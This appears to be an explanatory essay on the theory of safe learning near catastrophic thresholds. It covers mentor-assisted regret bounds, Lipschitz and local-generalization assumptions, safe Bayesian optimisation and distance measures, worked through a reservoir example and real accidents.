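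A good agent's regret must approach zero as T grows, and so must the share of rounds in which it asks for help. Without the second requirement, the agent could ask every time.

Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, which is too weak to guarantee against catastrophe. A risk averaging one in 100,000 per round leaves a chance of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, of surviving a million rounds. The total risk over the run must also approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive, since a sum of risks cannot shrink as the rounds go by. But the agent knows T in advance and is more careful from the first round when T is larger.

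### Borrowing advice from a similar situation

Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. Local generalization requires that, for some fixed L and every pair of situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Both payoffs on the left are in situation x, one from the mentor's advice for x and the other from the mentor's advice for x′. Lipschitz continuity instead compares the payoffs of the same action in two situations.

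The constant 2L, for a mentor who always picks the safest action, comes from applying Lipschitz continuity twice. Suppose the agent is in x and borrows the advice for x′:

1. The payoff of the borrowed action differs between x and x′ by at most L · d(x, x′).
2. In x′ the borrowed action is the safest one, so it is at least as safe there as m(x).
3. The payoff of m(x) also differs between x′ and x by at most L · d(x, x′).

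The borrowed action is therefore at most 2L · d(x, x′) worse than the right one. In the reservoir model, the bound holds with L = 1/w and without the factor of 2, because the threshold lies between any two levels at which the mentor acts differently.

The second step fails if the mentor switches actions at the wrong level. Suppose the mentor in the gentle reservoir, with θ = 0.5 and w = 0.5, holds the water up to a level of 0.6 and releases it above that. Just above 0.6, releasing is safe, but holding, which the mentor advises just below 0.6, carries a risk of 0.2. The two levels can be arbitrarily close, so no L satisfies the condition, even though the risk of each action changes with the water level at a rate of at most 2.

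### Why gentle risk is not enough

Even a very gentle risk curve does not make safe learning possible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose questions to its mentor become rare, there are cases where the mentor never fails but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Their construction places the situations at random on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other has a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from section to section without any jump in the risk. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

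Suppose the agent has a million rounds and can ask 1,000 questions, and the line has about 31,600 sections. With L = 1, a wrong action adds a risk of at most 0.000016, and 0.000008 on average. But the agent has to guess in about 97 per cent of the sections and guesses wrong in half of those, so it makes about 484,000 mistakes. Their risks add up to about 3.8, which leaves a survival chance of e^(−3.8), or roughly 2 per cent. Knowing L, or even the whole sequence of situations, in advance would not help the agent.

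The difficulty here is the mentor's policy, which switches between the two actions thousands of times without any pattern. A simple threshold hazard is nearly the opposite case, because the right action switches only once, even though the risk can change very steeply.

Learning theorists often measure the complexity of a set of policies by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every way of assigning one of two actions to each. Policies that hold water below some level and release it above have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them releases at a low level and holds at a higher one. In the construction with many sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T grows.

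### An agent that asks when it is far from familiar ground

If the mentor's policy comes from a known set with a finite VC dimension v, and the situations are not too concentrated in one place, an agent can satisfy both requirements. The algorithm in the 2024 paper combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a rule for asking:

1. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies and gives each one a weight. If there are infinitely many candidates, such as one for every possible threshold, it uses a finite list that approximates them.
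2. In each round, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up the action that this candidate recommends.
4. If the mentor has taken that action in a situation within a distance r of the current one, the agent takes it too. If not, it asks.

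Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the added risk of each mistake to L · r. The regret is at most the number of mistakes times L · r. With a suitable choice of r, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(vL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

where n is the number of numerical features that describe a situation. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how spread out the situations are. No region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if every situation were equally likely.

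With one feature, the bound shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds, compared with about two million times as many with ten features. The number of questions is also substantial, since its bound grows slightly faster than T^(5/6) with one feature.

The bound is proportional to L, as it is in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, which replaces Hedge with any method that learns well when mistakes are harmless. One of that paper's bounds measures regret in logarithms and also divides by the smallest possible payoff, which can be zero at a steep threshold, as it is for holding water above θ + w. In that case, only the paper's other bound, on the sum of the added risks, applies.

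### A jump in the right action

Neither paper states the constants in these general bounds, so we cannot use them to calculate a numerical bound for the reservoir. An appendix to the 2024 paper has a simpler algorithm with an explicit bound. It applies when situations lie along a line and the mentor's policy divides that line into at most K segments, with one action in each. The reservoir has K = 2, with "hold" below θ and "release" above it.

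The agent divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, where g is a number it chooses. It asks the mentor on its first visit to a bucket and copies that answer on later visits. Once it has used a bucket T/g times, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. It needs to know T, but not L or K.

In the reservoir, only the bucket that contains θ can mislead the agent. A copied answer there adds a risk of at most L/g, and the agent uses the bucket at most about T/g times before splitting it. The added risks sum to at most LT/g². The next bucket around θ is half as long, so it contributes at most half as much, and so on. The total is at most 2LT/g². For a policy with up to K segments, Plaut and colleagues obtain 2LKT/g². If g = T^c, then

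regret ≤ 2LKT^(1−2c)

and the agent asks at most (D + 4)T^c questions, where D is the distance between the lowest and highest situations it meets. The regret shrinks as T grows if c is more than ½, and questions become rare if c is less than 1.

This bound holds even if an adversary chooses every water level. In the standard theory of online learning, an adversary can make anyone learning a threshold keep making mistakes forever, by always choosing a level between the highest at which the learner knows to hold and the lowest at which it knows to release. The adversary can still do that here, but each mistake adds less risk as the gap between those two levels closes.

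So the theory allows the right action to change abruptly. The mentor switches from holding to releasing at θ, but close to θ the wrong action is almost as safe as the right one. Local generalization requires two actions to carry the same risk wherever the mentor switches between them.

### The bound for the reservoir

Suppose the agent manages the reservoir for a million rounds with c = 0.75. A mentor who knows θ never causes a catastrophe, so the agent's regret is its own total chance of causing one. The bound on this regret is 2 × L × 2 × 1,000,000^(−0.5), or 0.004L. The agent asks at most about 158,000 questions, or about one in six rounds.

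| Distance over which the risk climbs from 0 to 1, in a 50-metre reservoir | L | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe | Chance if levels are random | Rounds needed for a bound of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 | 0.004 | 0.00008 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 cm | 100 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 5 cm | 1,000 | 4 (uninformative) | 0.08 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The guarantee is strong when L = 1, but it allows a 40 per cent chance of losing the dam when L = 100 and is meaningless when L = 1,000.

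These are upper bounds, and the expected risk can be much lower. If every water level is equally likely in each round, the water enters the bucket around θ only about 32 times in a million rounds. A copied answer there adds a risk of L/(12g), averaged over the possible positions of θ within the bucket. The total is therefore about 31 × L/(12 × 31,623), or 0.00008L, which is about a fiftieth of the bound.

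A real reservoir may be closer to the worst case. Operators who want to store as much water as possible will keep the level just below the danger point for months, so the agent will use the dangerous bucket far more often than it would if levels were random.

Restoring the bound of 0.004 at L = 100 takes ten billion rounds. An agent making one decision a minute would need just under two years for a million rounds and about 19,000 years for ten billion. The longer run has a better bound only because the agent gets about 158 million questions and much shorter buckets.

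The agent could instead ask more often within the original million rounds. To get the bound at L = 100 down to 0.004, it would have to raise c to about 0.92. The limit on questions would then be about 1.6 million, more than the number of rounds, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent ever acts alone. For a fixed T, if L is 100 times larger, the agent needs ten times as many buckets to keep the same bound.

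### A jump in the payoff

Now suppose the dam is certain to fail if the agent holds the water when the level is above θ, and someone is certain to drown if the agent releases it when the level is below θ. No L satisfies local generalization, because levels just above and just below θ require different actions and the wrong one is always fatal. The bucket algorithm would still run, but with random water levels it would have a probability of about 0.94 of causing a catastrophe in the million rounds. Its buckets are only 1.6 mm long in a 50-metre reservoir, but a mistake a fraction of a millimetre from θ is now as bad as one several metres away.

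A better algorithm cannot solve this problem in general. Plaut and colleagues prove this even for a simple set of policies with VC dimension 2, where the mentor takes one action inside some interval of the line and another action everywhere else, and situations arrive at random. If every departure from the mentor's policy is fatal, any agent that rarely asks the mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run.

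Suppose there are a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and the interval is one of about 31,600 equal sections. The agent has at most about a 3 per cent chance of finding the interval by asking, and it will enter it about 32 times. The usual action is fatal there the first time, and the unusual action is fatal everywhere else, so the probability of catastrophe is about 97 per cent. Under local generalization with L = 1, such a narrow interval would be almost harmless. A wrong action inside it would add a risk of at most 0.000016, because a situation in which that action is right is always very close by.

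Real hazards can have this shape. The plutonium tank at Los Alamos was critical only briefly, between two subcritical states.

The theorem still allows safe learning at some jumps. If the right action changes only once as the water level rises, and the levels arrive at random, the agent can avoid all mistakes by asking the mentor only when the level is between the highest at which the mentor held the water and the lowest at which the mentor released it. Plaut and colleagues also argue that a better encoding of the situation could restore local generalization.

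### A mentor who keeps a margin

Local generalization can hold even where the risk jumps, if the mentor stays away from the jump. Suppose both actions are perfectly safe between 0.40 and 0.50, but above 0.50 holding is certain to destroy the dam, and below 0.40 releasing is certain to drown someone. A cautious mentor switches from holding to releasing at 0.45.

The risk jumps at 0.40 and at 0.50, so it is not Lipschitz continuous. But borrowed advice can be fatal only if it comes from a level at least 0.05 away. For example, at a level above 0.50, the advice to hold must have come from below 0.45. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 1/0.05 = 20, and the bound for a million rounds is 0.08.

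The actual risk is zero. Each bucket is only about 0.00003 long, so the agent never borrows advice from as far away as 0.05. It stays safe as long as its buckets are shorter than the mentor's margin. If the margin shrank to 5 cm of water, L would be 1,000 and the bound would be uninformative, but the agent would still never make a fatal mistake.

This works only if there are levels at which both actions are safe and the mentor knows where they are. A mentor at Edenville who judged the danger by the distance between the water and the crest would have kept the lake high on the afternoon the dam collapsed. An agent that copied this mentor perfectly would have lost the dam with zero regret, because regret measures only the harm the agent causes beyond what the mentor would have caused.

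### Abstaining instead of asking

The agent that Liaw and Plaut study has no mentor, but it can abstain and receive a reward of zero. If it acts, it follows a policy it learned earlier and observes a noisy reward. The reward is at most 1 and has no lower limit, but it can fall by at most L per unit of distance between situations. The agent knows that the reward is positive in one familiar situation.

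An agent that acts in the first round whatever its situation can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, the agent can find out only by acting whether it would gain 1 or lose a huge amount, so no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret per round approaches zero.

The algorithm abstains in any situation farther than ln T from the familiar one. Within that distance, it divides the situations into small regions and acts in each until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful. For a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, so one action can lose at most about 13.8L. That is about 13.8 if L is 1 and about 1,380 if L is 100. Both losses are small compared with the up to 1,000,000 that the agent could gain over those rounds.

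This reasoning fails if the reward can jump. If the reward drops to −2,000,000 at a distance of 5, the agent will act the first time it meets a situation at that distance, because it has no evidence against doing so. That one action loses more reward than the agent could gain in the entire run.

The guarantee is also weaker in kind than the one for an agent with a mentor. The average regret per round approaches zero, but the total may keep growing. With one feature, total regret over T rounds can grow roughly as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds before constants and logarithms. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no single error in their model is irreparable for every T, because a long enough run can absorb any finite loss. The guarantee therefore suits an investor who can recover from losses better than people living below a dam, who may not survive its failure. The algorithm also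 needs to know L. Liaw and Plaut leave rewards that are not smooth, or are smooth only in pieces, to future work.

### Safe trials with a known Lipschitz constant

Engineers use Bayesian optimisation to tune machines when each trial is expensive. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which settings to try next. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the method must never try a setting whose safety score is below a minimum h.

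One version, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, comes from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. It uses nearly the same test as the Mars rover. After a trial at setting x gives a measured score y, with an error of at most E, the agent may try another setting x′ if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. Even a badly wrong statistical model would not make a trial unsafe, because the agent uses the model only to choose among settings that have already passed this test.

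Earlier methods relied on the statistical model for safety, and programmers usually replaced its proven error bounds with rules of thumb. In the paper's tests, one of these methods, SafeOpt, used a rule of thumb and tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on a test function. With a proven bound, no runs were unsafe. But the proven bound depends on a measure of the function's complexity that is very hard to know in practice, and setting that measure to a quarter of its true value resulted in 1,338 unsafe runs.

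A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret, but the agent can't safely estimate it from its own trials. In one experiment, the paper calculated the slope of the test function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent to the steepest value, which requires already knowing the function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests using physical knowledge or detailed simulations instead. A review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), suggests something similar but warns that finding an upper bound on the constant is "not trivial".

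The method can work on real machines. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended it to several safety constraints at once and used it to tune the steering of a self-driving test car. The algorithm chose new settings after each lap, and the car never left the track or violated another constraint. Steering suits the method because engineers can study beforehand how strongly the car responds to each setting. But a simulation gives a useful L only if it includes the part that will fail, and the strength calculations for the I-35W bridge left that part out.

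The safety proof also works under a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that L · d can be replaced by any continuous function of distance that starts at zero and keeps increasing. This covers a curve with infinite slope at one point, such as √(x − θ), if the agent uses the square root of the distance. It does not cover a jump, because the score can then change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

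### Jumps in different places

Another line of research allows for jumps by using piecewise Lipschitz functions, which change gently within each of several regions but can jump at the borders between them. For example, as a seller raises the minimum price in an auction, the revenue drops abruptly once that price passes the highest bid. The seller has to choose the minimum price for each auction before seeing the bids.

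If an adversary chooses where the jumps are, the seller can keep doing badly indefinitely. Cohen-Addad and Kanade (2016) note in *Online Optimization of Smoothed Piecewise Constant Functions* that any learner's total regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even if the functions are flat between jumps. They show that some uncertainty about where the jumps are is enough to bring the average regret per round toward zero as T grows.

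Balcan, Dick and Vitercik (2018), in *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization*, replace that uncertainty with a more general condition called dispersion. A sequence of T functions is dispersed if no small region contains the jumps of many of them. Suppose that at most k of the functions jump within any distance r of a given point. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner adjusts one setting, the total regret is at most about

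√T + k + TLr

apart from logarithmic factors. Here L is the Lipschitz constant between the jumps.

A dam with a fixed threshold is the worst case for this bound because the jump is in the same place every night, so k = T and the bound is uninformative. If the threshold varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 8,000 of a million thresholds fall within 0.001 of any given level. Dispersion depends on the same random variation that turns a jump in the outcome into a gradual rise in the risk.

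A smaller r lowers k, but the √T term remains. *Learning piecewise Lipschitz functions in changing environments* (2019) constructs dispersed functions for which every algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to √T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000. A seller who loses the equivalent of 1,000 auctions out of a million loses 0.1% of the possible revenue. If each unit of regret is instead an expected dam failure, the average risk per night is also 0.1%, but the chance of getting through all million nights without a failure is practically zero.

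## Choosing a distance measure that registers the threshold

Whether a jump in risk breaks the guarantee depends on the distance measure as well as the hazard. Plaut and colleagues (2025) use this point to defend local generalization, with the example of the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. They accept that the condition may fail if cancer risk jumps at 3 mm and the encoding, which turns a situation into numbers, records only size. But they call that encoding naive and argue that a more nuanced one would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

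The agent doesn't have to construct that encoding. Before acting alone, it only has to know how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor recommended the same action. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds that a suitable encoding only has to exist, and the agent doesn't need to know which one it is.

### A suitable measure always exists

Existence is a very weak requirement. Take any function f, however many jumps it has, and define a new distance:

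d′(x, x′) = |x − x′| + |f(x) − f(x′)|

The difference between f(x) and f(x′) never exceeds d′, so f is Lipschitz continuous with L = 1. If the risk of cancer is 0.01 for spots up to 3 mm and 0.30 for larger ones, spots of 2.9 and 3 mm are still 0.1 apart under d′, but spots of 3 and 3.1 mm are 0.1 + 0.29 = 0.39 apart.

Local generalization is just as easy to guarantee, by adding 1 to the distance between two situations whenever the mentor would act differently in them. Two payoffs never differ by more than 1, so the condition then holds with L = 1 for every hazard and every mentor. But an agent that could compute this distance would have almost nothing left to learn. In the reservoir example, it could ask the mentor once on each side of the threshold, then use the distance alone to tell which answer applied.

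A distance measure can also satisfy the Lipschitz condition without being useful. If any two different situations are 1 apart, every risk curve is Lipschitz with L = 1, but no new situation is ever close to one the agent has seen, so the agent keeps asking.

The real assumption is therefore that whatever judges familiarity, such as a sensor, a neural network or a rule, will put 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart before the agent has learned that they differ. Plaut and colleagues concede much of this. They compare needing perfect distances to needing a perfect out-of-distribution detector, a program that recognises inputs unlike those it learned from, and they call that a major open problem.

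### Distances learned from consequences

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, already build distances much like d′. A bisimulation metric counts two situations as close if they bring similar rewards and lead to situations that are themselves close. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, study this version:

d(x, x′) = |r(x) − r(x′)| + γW

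Here r is the expected immediate reward, W is the distance between the situations likely to come next, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. The agent's expected long-run rewards from two situations never differ by more than d, so expected long-run reward is Lipschitz by construction.

This works only if the agent has experienced the differences in reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that when rewards are rare or nearly constant, the learned distances can collapse, putting together situations that should be apart. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a bound that quantifies the problem. The largest distance between any two situations is at most a constant times the largest difference in immediate reward. Suppose a reservoir agent receives a reward of 1 for every night the dam holds and has never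 lost a dam. It has seen only one reward value, so any distance it estimates from that experience is zero, even between levels on opposite sides of θ.

Liang and colleagues prevent the collapse by using random draws from a learned prediction of the reward, a method that helped simulated robots explore. The randomness keeps situations distinct, but it can't show where an unseen threshold lies.

### Knowing the threshold without crossing it

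An agent can learn about a threshold from more than its own safe experience. Physics is the best source where the theory is complete, since engineers can calculate k for a vessel that nobody has filled. An incomplete theory can mislead them, as it did with thin shells. Records also help if someone else has crossed the same threshold. A record of safe operation is much weaker evidence, since the Los Alamos accident happened after seven years of safe operation.

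Engineers can cross a threshold harmlessly in a sufficiently complete simulation. A recent variant of this approach trains a machine-learning model on many simulated collapses, then applies it to a system that has not collapsed. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) reports that its model, TipPFN, estimated closeness to a tipping point from short, noisy records and performed well on kinds of tipping absent from its training. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) cautions that deep-learning warnings in general can come earlier than those from critical slowing down but are prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) adds that a model with small short-term prediction errors may still fail to predict a regime it was not trained on.

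A mentor who knows the threshold can pass it on only if the agent asks about the right case. An agent that regards a 3.1 mm spot as familiar, because it once asked about a 3 mm spot, has no particular reason to ask again. The algorithm in the 2025 paper also asks at random, in about 3 per cent of rounds for a million-round run with one feature. On average, it would see about 30 patients with such spots before randomly asking about one. A hospital might correct the mistake at that point, but a dam operator can't repeat such a mistake 30 times before correcting it.

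### Coordinates that put the threshold in a known place

Each of the engineering and financial hazards has a natural variable whose threshold is known in advance, but for each one people have also relied on a reading that did not show the danger.

| Hazard | Coordinate | Threshold | Where a reading misled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | Multiplication factor k | 1 | At Los Alamos, stirring raised k without adding any plutonium |
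| Structural failure | Load divided by capacity | 1 | The I-35W calculations left out the weakest parts |
| Overtopping | Height of the water above the crest | 0 | Edenville Dam failed with the lake below its original crest |
| Bank run | Withdrawals divided by what the bank can pay without harming those who stay | 1 | Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio looked healthy |

The right coordinate lets experience with one vessel or bridge carry over to another, because the threshold has the same value in both. But the coordinate alone doesn't make points on opposite sides of the threshold dissimilar. For example, k values of 0.999 and 1.001 are only 0.002 apart.

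One remedy is to measure distance by the ratio of the remaining margins. For two subcritical vessels, the distance could be

|ln(1 − k) − ln(1 − k′)|

Moving from k = 0.9 to 0.99 then covers a distance of 2.3, as does moving from 0.99 to 0.999. Criticality is infinitely far away. If the agent treats a situation as familiar only when it is within 0.1 of a known safe one, it can use up at most about a tenth of the remaining margin before it has to ask again.

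Unlike d′, this measure requires only quantities that engineers can estimate beforehand. It means asking more questions near the threshold, and it protects nobody if it uses the wrong margin, such as the height of the crest above the lake at Edenville.

### Thresholds that depend on speed, history or belief

Some thresholds do not occur at a fixed value of any single variable. The description also has to include how fast conditions are changing for rate-induced tipping, and the system's current state where there is hysteresis, as in an ice sheet.

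For a bank, the description has to include what depositors expect one another to do. Supervisors can't measure those expectations directly, but they could use proxies, such as the uninsured share of deposits and how closely the depositors are connected. Both would have been more informative about Silicon Valley Bank than its capital ratio.

Each extra number in the description makes the bounds shrink more slowly as T grows. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the bounds on the added risk and on the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. The table leaves out logarithms, L and other constants, so it shows how the bounds scale, not actual probabilities.

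| Dimensions n | T^(−1/(2n+2)) for a million rounds | Rounds needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10⁹ |
| 3 | 0.18 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10³³ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve with time when n is large. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

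Theory can remove dimensions again. Five numbers describe the bank that could survive withdrawals of 43.3: its deposits, its cash, its loans, the price buyers will pay for the loans, and the withdrawals. Someone who knows the formula can combine them into one margin, which reduces the figure in the table from 0.32 to 0.03. The factor k likewise combines the amount, shape and surroundings of nuclear fuel into one number, but nobody has a comparable formula for depositors' expectations.

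### What learned representations pick up

An agent would often get its distances from a neural network that turns images or text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Similar inputs are supposed to have similar embeddings. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that embeddings can leave out the quantity that matters.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. A learned safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed in 85 per cent of trials with only an ordinary camera, but always succeeded when it also had an infrared camera.

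A simple classifier using embeddings of the ordinary images still labelled 87 per cent of moments correctly as safe or unsafe, but that figure was inflated because most moments were safe. When Kim and colleagues weighted safe and unsafe moments equally, accuracy fell to 63 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for infrared. They call a missing quantity like temperature an "unknown unknown", because the robot can't be uncertain about something its description of the world doesn't contain. Training with infrared made the robot safer even when it later had only the ordinary camera, though the robot also became more cautious.

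Text embeddings can similarly fail to register differences between numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with questions such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company. The question's embedding should be closer to that of a sentence about a 20 per cent stake than to that of one about a 5 per cent stake. On average, the models ranked the right sentence first 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Deng and colleagues point out that notes recording blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 have nearly identical wording but describe very different risks. An agent that used such embeddings to judge familiarity could easily treat the two patients as similar.

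Out-of-distribution detectors can fail in the same way. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its embeddings to detect pictures of dogs. Given one dog and one familiar image, the detector ranked the dog as less familiar only about 54 per cent of the time, because the classifier's training hadn't required the features that separate dogs from cats. In tests on larger models, using only the most relevant features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting those features required the unfamiliar images, which wouldn't be available in advance for a system in use.

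Some newer detectors do much better on their own tests. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 15 detectors in six environments, and the best scored about 96 per cent on a similar ranking measure. But the paper warns that these detectors cannot guarantee safety, because a missed alarm may let a hazardous operation continue.

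Unfamiliarity is also different from danger. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) examines a model that looks for security flaws in software. The model's accuracy fell from 83 to 48 per cent as the code got farther from its training examples. But the model handled the farthest code, which came from a different period, better than code from other projects. A repair can also make a program safe while barely changing its text. The repaired programs that the model wrongly flagged were closer to flawed code than those it correctly passed.

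*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which Plaut co-wrote, compared ways for an agent to decide when to hand control to an expert. Across 19 simulated environments, no method came first in more than three environments. Handing over at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the agent's confidence clearly beat an out-of-distribution detector in ten. This is only indirect evidence about thresholds, because Danesh and colleagues tested one such detector and did not choose the environments for their sharp boundaries.

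Unfamiliarity is a better warning when the training data stop short of the danger. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a filter without an out-of-distribution detector classed unsafe states as safe with high confidence. Adding a detector made a simulated vehicle safer in tests from 181 difficult starting points. The training data came from an expert controller that took evasive action near the boundary, which left the model uncertain there. A cautious mentor would leave a similar gap in an agent's experience, but operators who have worked close to a threshold for years would not.

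Training a network on examples of failure can teach it where the boundary is, but this brings back the steepness. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a safety score learned from images labelled "safe" or "failed" changes almost in a single jump, which gives a robot little warning. They penalised steepness during training and added data from the robot's ordinary behaviour. The robot then picked up an open bag without spilling it in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 38 per cent for a filter that switched abruptly between normal and safe behaviour. The smoother score gave earlier warning of a spill but didn't change the point at which the bag spills. The method also needs examples of failure, which are easy to collect for spilled bags but not for burst dams.

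## Learning where an unknown threshold lies

An agent with no examples of failure still learns something from each level it survives. How much it learns depends on the source of the uncertainty. In a hazard-rate model, each period at a given level brings a new chance of catastrophe, as with a dam whose strength varies from night to night. In an unknown-threshold model, catastrophe occurs if and only if the level exceeds a fixed, unknown value, as with a dam whose strength never changes.

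### A level once survived

Suppose an operator estimates that holding the water at a certain level for one night carries a 1 per cent risk of failure. The chance of surviving 1,000 nights at that level is 99 per cent if the threshold is fixed, but 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, if the risk is independent each night.

| | Hazard-rate model | Unknown-threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at the same level | A new risk every night | No further risk |
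| Going back down | Lowers the nightly risk | Makes no difference |
| Going higher than ever before | Raises the nightly risk | A single risk, taken on the way up |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 nights at a 1% risk | 0.004% | 99% |

In this respect a fixed threshold is less dangerous than smooth risk, because a level that has proved safe stays safe. The Lipschitz condition does not guarantee this. A nightly risk of 1 per cent at every level satisfies the condition with L = 0, but still destroys almost every dam within 1,000 nights.

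A safe record is weaker evidence in the hazard-rate model. An operator who doesn't know the nightly risk can conclude from 1,000 safe nights, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it is below about 0.3 per cent. At that level, the dam would still have about a two-in-three chance of failing within a year.

Past safe operation also shows that a level is safe only as long as the threshold stays where it is. Solids were slowly building up in the tank at Los Alamos, so each safe year was evidence about a tank that held less solid material than it did later.

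### Why small steps don't help

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the dam has survived a level of 0.6. The threshold must then lie between 0.6 and 1, and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Raising the water to 0.8 crosses it with probability 0.2/0.4, or 50 per cent.

Going slowly makes no difference. If the operator takes twenty steps of 0.01, the first crosses the threshold with probability 0.01/0.40, or 2.5 per cent, and the last, if the dam gets that far, with probability 0.01/0.21, or 4.8 per cent. The chance of surviving all twenty is

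39/40 × 38/39 × … × 20/21 = 20/40 = 1/2

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the result does not depend on the size of the steps. An agent that considered only the next step would see a risk of a few per cent each time, yet have an even chance of losing the dam by the end.

Small steps help only if something changes before the threshold is reached, as the neutron count does in a subcritical tank, or if the agent can ask a mentor who knows where the threshold is. Suppose seepage becomes visible once the water is within 0.02 of the threshold. With steps of 0.01, the agent would always see seepage before the water reached the threshold, but a step of 0.05 could take the water past the threshold before any seepage was visible.

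Without a warning, an operator has to decide when to stop. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, credit the economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel with solving this problem. Suppose each extra 0.01 of water is worth 1, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 30. At level x, the next 0.01 has a probability of 0.01/(1 − x) of crossing the threshold, so the expected loss is 0.3/(1 − x). That is less than 1 until x reaches 0.7, so an operator at 0.6 should climb to 0.7, accepting a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. An operator who has already reached 0.8 safely should stay there, because the expected loss from going higher exceeds the gain, and going back gives up water without reducing the risk.

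If the loss from the catastrophe is 100 or more, the operator should never start. This kind of learning is of little use to someone who regards the loss as irreparable, no matter how valuable it would be to know where the threshold lies.

### When the catastrophe comes late

So far, the operator has found out immediately whether a level is safe, but with many hazards this takes longer. Warming may already have passed the temperature at which the loss of Greenland's ice sheet becomes inevitable, and nobody would be able to tell for some time.

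In Liski and Salanié's model, crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a random delay. Once triggered, the catastrophe has a constant chance of occurring in each short interval of time, whatever the planner does next. The planner sees the catastrophe but not the trigger.

At any date, the past may therefore have set off something that has not yet happened. Liski and Salanié call the probability of this, given that no catastrophe has occurred so far, the legacy of the past. If F is the probability that the threshold lies below the highest level ever reached, and p is the probability of having got this far without a catastrophe, then

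legacy = 1 − (1 − F)/p

Suppose again that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, that the delay averages ten years, and that the level rises from 0 to 0.6 and stays there. The legacy then depends on how fast the level rose.

| Years since reaching 0.6 | Legacy if the level rose all at once | Legacy if it rose steadily over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 32% |
| 10 | 36% | 15% |
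| 20 | 17% | 6% |
| 30 | 7% | 2% |

The slow climb leaves a smaller legacy because it reached most levels long ago, and any catastrophe they triggered would probably have occurred by now. But a planner who climbs at 0.02 a year and stops only when disaster strikes will still, on average, have gone 0.2 beyond the threshold.

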